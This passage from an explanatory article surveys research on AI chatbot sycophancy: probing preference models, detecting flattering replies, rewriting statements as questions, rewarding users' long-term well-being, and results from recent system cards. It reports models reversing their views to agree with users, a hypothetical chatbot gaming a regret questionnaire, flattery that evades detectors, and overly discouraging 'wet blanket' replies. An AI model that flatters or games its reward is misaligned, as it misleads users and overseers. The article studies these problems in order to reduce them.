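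| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Removing a direction for agreement made the models side with wrong users less often, but it also made them side with right users less often or perform worse in some other way. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in these models. This makes sense because users are often right, so a preference model that ignores what they say discards evidence.

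The finding seems to conflict with the work of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could change sycophantic agreement in chatbots without affecting genuine agreement. The two teams studied different kinds of model and found their directions in different ways, so a better method might separate the two kinds of agreement in preference models. At present, a developer who uses this correction risks making a chatbot contradict people indiscriminately. The tests also covered only questions with a known answer, and distinguishing the two kinds of agreement is probably harder when nobody knows the answer, such as whether the partner is angry.

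### Detecting sycophancy in replies

If software could recognise sycophantic replies, a company could filter them out of its training data or score them lower. Jiang and colleagues measured how well software can recognise them. As in the test described earlier, they counted a reply as sycophantic if the user's stated preference reversed the model's usual view.

Jiang and colleagues collected 290,460 replies from 17 models on 600 everyday topics. The share of reversals ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B, and more capable models generally reversed less. The share also varied by topic, from 13% for health to 32% for relationships. They suggest that models give way more when a topic seems to be a matter of personal preference. Some of that may be reasonable. If someone says they would like to try working from home, that preference is relevant to whether it would be good for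 them, even though the study treats it as uninformative.

The detectors were given only the reply, without the user's message. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a detector ranks a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, so random guessing would score 50%. The best of 14 detectors averaged 70%, while two language models with no special training scored 59% and 54% when asked to judge the replies. Detectors did worse on models from families they had not been trained on. Training on several families at once helped, but replies from GPT-5.6 Luna remained almost impossible to classify.

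The best detector classified 65% of replies correctly in tests where half were sycophantic. That is too inaccurate for warning users, which is how the researchers intend it to be used. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds of reply and one reply in ten is sycophantic. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 65 of the 100 sycophantic ones and 315 of the 900 others, so only about one warning in six would be right.

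A company could do better with its own models, because it can see the whole conversation and ask the model the same question again without the user's opinion. It could then lower the score of any reply that departs from the model's usual answer without a reason. This would also penalise unwarranted disagreement, such as a model becoming more negative whenever a user sounds enthusiastic. But it would treat the model's usual answer as correct, so it would not penalise a reassuring reply that the model gives to everyone. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach the model to flatter in ways that the detector misses, a problem Williams and colleagues encountered when they filtered their training data.

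### Turning statements into questions

Models are less sycophantic when users ask a question than when they assert a claim. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that differed in certainty, whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and whether they began with "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

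Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to statements scored higher, especially when the user claimed to believe or be convinced of something. Beginning with "I" had a smaller effect. All the scores were fairly low, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 11.

The researchers then told the models to turn a statement into a question before answering. In their statistical model, this divided the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 2.6. Having a separate model do the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original statement, divided the odds by about 5.4. Telling the model not to be sycophantic divided them by about 1.9. Users can do the same rewriting by asking "Is this a good plan?" instead of saying that it is.

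This method changes the input and needs no training. A developer could also use it to produce data for training a model to answer a statement as it would answer the equivalent question, though the study did not test this.

The rewriting removes signs of the user's feelings along with the bias. "I'm convinced he's angry with me" becomes "Is he angry with her?", which no longer shows that she is upset, so the reply may be balanced but cold. Dubois and colleagues warn that the method could reduce empathy where people need it and subtly change what someone meant. A developer might avoid some of this by having one model answer the question and another use the original message to respond to the feeling. The experiment also tested only single messages written by a model. The method offers little to someone who seeks reassurance, like the woman, because her message each evening is already a question.

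### Rewarding later benefit

None of these methods directly rewards a chatbot for leaving people better off. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Its example is someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals and hears that the other person is probably busy. Each answer may be fine on its own, but over several weeks the answers could delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who sees only one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

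The paper describes three kinds of training signal, which require different amounts of effort. The easiest is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate ambiguity, inviting another perspective or keeping support separate from endorsement. Researchers would still need to check that these qualities lead to better outcomes. A harder option is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, which would give the chatbot feedback at every turn, but someone must first decide what counts as a good outcome. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by their later results, for instance by asking people weeks afterwards whether they regret what they did.

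The paper reports no experiment, but some invented numbers show what such a signal would have to achieve. Suppose a developer scores every reply from 0 to 1 for immediate approval, A, and for later benefit, O, and trains the chatbot on

reward = (1 − w)A + wO,

where w is the weight given to later benefit. Validation scores 0.9 for approval and 0.3 for benefit. A warm challenge scores 0.7 and 0.6, and a cold challenge 0.4 and 0.45.

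| Weight on later benefit (w) | Validation | Warm challenge | Cold challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Validation scores 0.9 − 0.6w and the warm challenge scores 0.7 − 0.1w. They tie at w = 0.4, and above that the warm challenge scores higher. The cold challenge never scores highest, because the warm one does better on both approval and benefit. With these numbers, the developer could give later benefit any weight without making the chatbot cold.

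That conclusion holds only if the chatbot sometimes produces warm challenges, because training can't reinforce a reply the model never gives. If the model could only validate or challenge coldly, training would favour the cold challenge once w passed about 0.77, and the developer might decide that honesty and warmth are incompatible. The study of warmth training suggests this risk is real, since its models seemed to associate warmth with going along with users. Developers may therefore need to write examples of warm disagreement before any reward can favour it. The examples should include how to respond when someone takes a challenge badly, because a model that challenges people more will need to repair more ruptures.

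### Objections and practical difficulties

A chatbot rewarded for disagreeing may learn to disagree by reflex. Its replies would then be as uninformative as flattery, because they would still depend on what the user said instead of on the facts. Developers can guard against this by testing models on both users who are right and users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues did so and found that their correction for sycophancy had a drawback that testing only one group would have missed.

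Training for well-being can also be paternalistic. The woman who asked whether her partner was angry may resent a chatbot that decides she has a problem with checking. *Position* suggests letting people choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any challenge, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's choices, but those who most need a coach may be the least likely to pick one. Someone who is sure his neighbours are spying on him will probably want a collaborator. *Position* concedes that defaults and labels would steer people even if the mode were optional.

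People also disagree about what a benefit is, for example whether it is better to leave a difficult marriage or to stay and work on it. A developer could measure progress towards goals users state themselves, which avoids imposing a single view of a good life. However, some people's goals are part of the harmful pattern. The woman might say that her goal is to know every evening that her partner isn't angry. A measure based only on her satisfaction would also leave out his interests. *Position* proposes adding limits on harm to other people and asks companies to publish what each mode is trained for.

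Outcomes arrive late and depend on many things besides the chatbot. If the woman feels better in a month, the cause could be a conversation, a holiday or her partner's new job, and nobody could tell which of a hundred replies had helped. Later outcomes are therefore a poor way to score single replies, but they are more practical for choosing between versions of a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, about the size of the significant effects in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, a company would need roughly 390 people in each group. For a difference of 0.05, it would need about 6,300 per group. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial of that size for months, provided enough participants answered the follow-up questions.

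Asking those questions raises a privacy problem. A company would have to contact people about their marriages or their health weeks after a conversation, and keep the answers linked to what they had said. *Position* accepts that the collection must be voluntary and minimal. Even to notice the woman's habit, the chatbot or the company must connect her conversations from different evenings. A product could let users turn on such a check and store only a count of similar questions.

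Finally, a model can learn to score better on the measure without helping anyone. If the reward came from a questionnaire about regret, a chatbot could earn it by persuading people that their decisions had been wise. In the worked example, if this raised the measured benefit of validation from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing its real benefit, the warm challenge would earn the higher reward only if w exceeded 0.67 instead of 0.4. At a measured benefit of 0.6, it would not do so at any w below 1. It would be safer to measure things the chatbot can't easily influence, such as whether someone still checks their partner's messages ten times a night, than to ask people how they feel about its advice.

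### Results for recent models

In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that in its own tests the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers fear this trade-off, though it appears mild here. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish that reducing sycophancy caused the extra discouragement, but it does show the value of measuring both.

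Results on users' well-being are less encouraging. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as earlier models overall but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse. Anthropic says it largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions on its website. It found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8, and describes Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's on a set of safety tests that includes well-being. These tests cover much more than sycophancy, so they cannot show whether the models have become better at disagreeing.

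OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the company's first results from tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. The tests followed an update to the model, which is now old, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but that figure covers signs of distress in general and depends on the company's own definition of a desirable response.

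Outside evidence is less favourable. Губайловский reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider (*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*) that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown. Anthropic's models could still be becoming less sycophantic even if models in general are becoming more so, and the results may also depend on which form of sycophancy a test measures.

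None of these results describes how a model treats the same person over several separate sessions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn tests, but a multi-turn test is usually just one longer conversation. Companies could fill part of this gap without studying real people by having a simulated user return on ten evenings with a similar worry. They could run the test with the product's memory on and off, and score whether the tenth reply is more agreeable than the first and whether the chatbot ever mentions the pattern.
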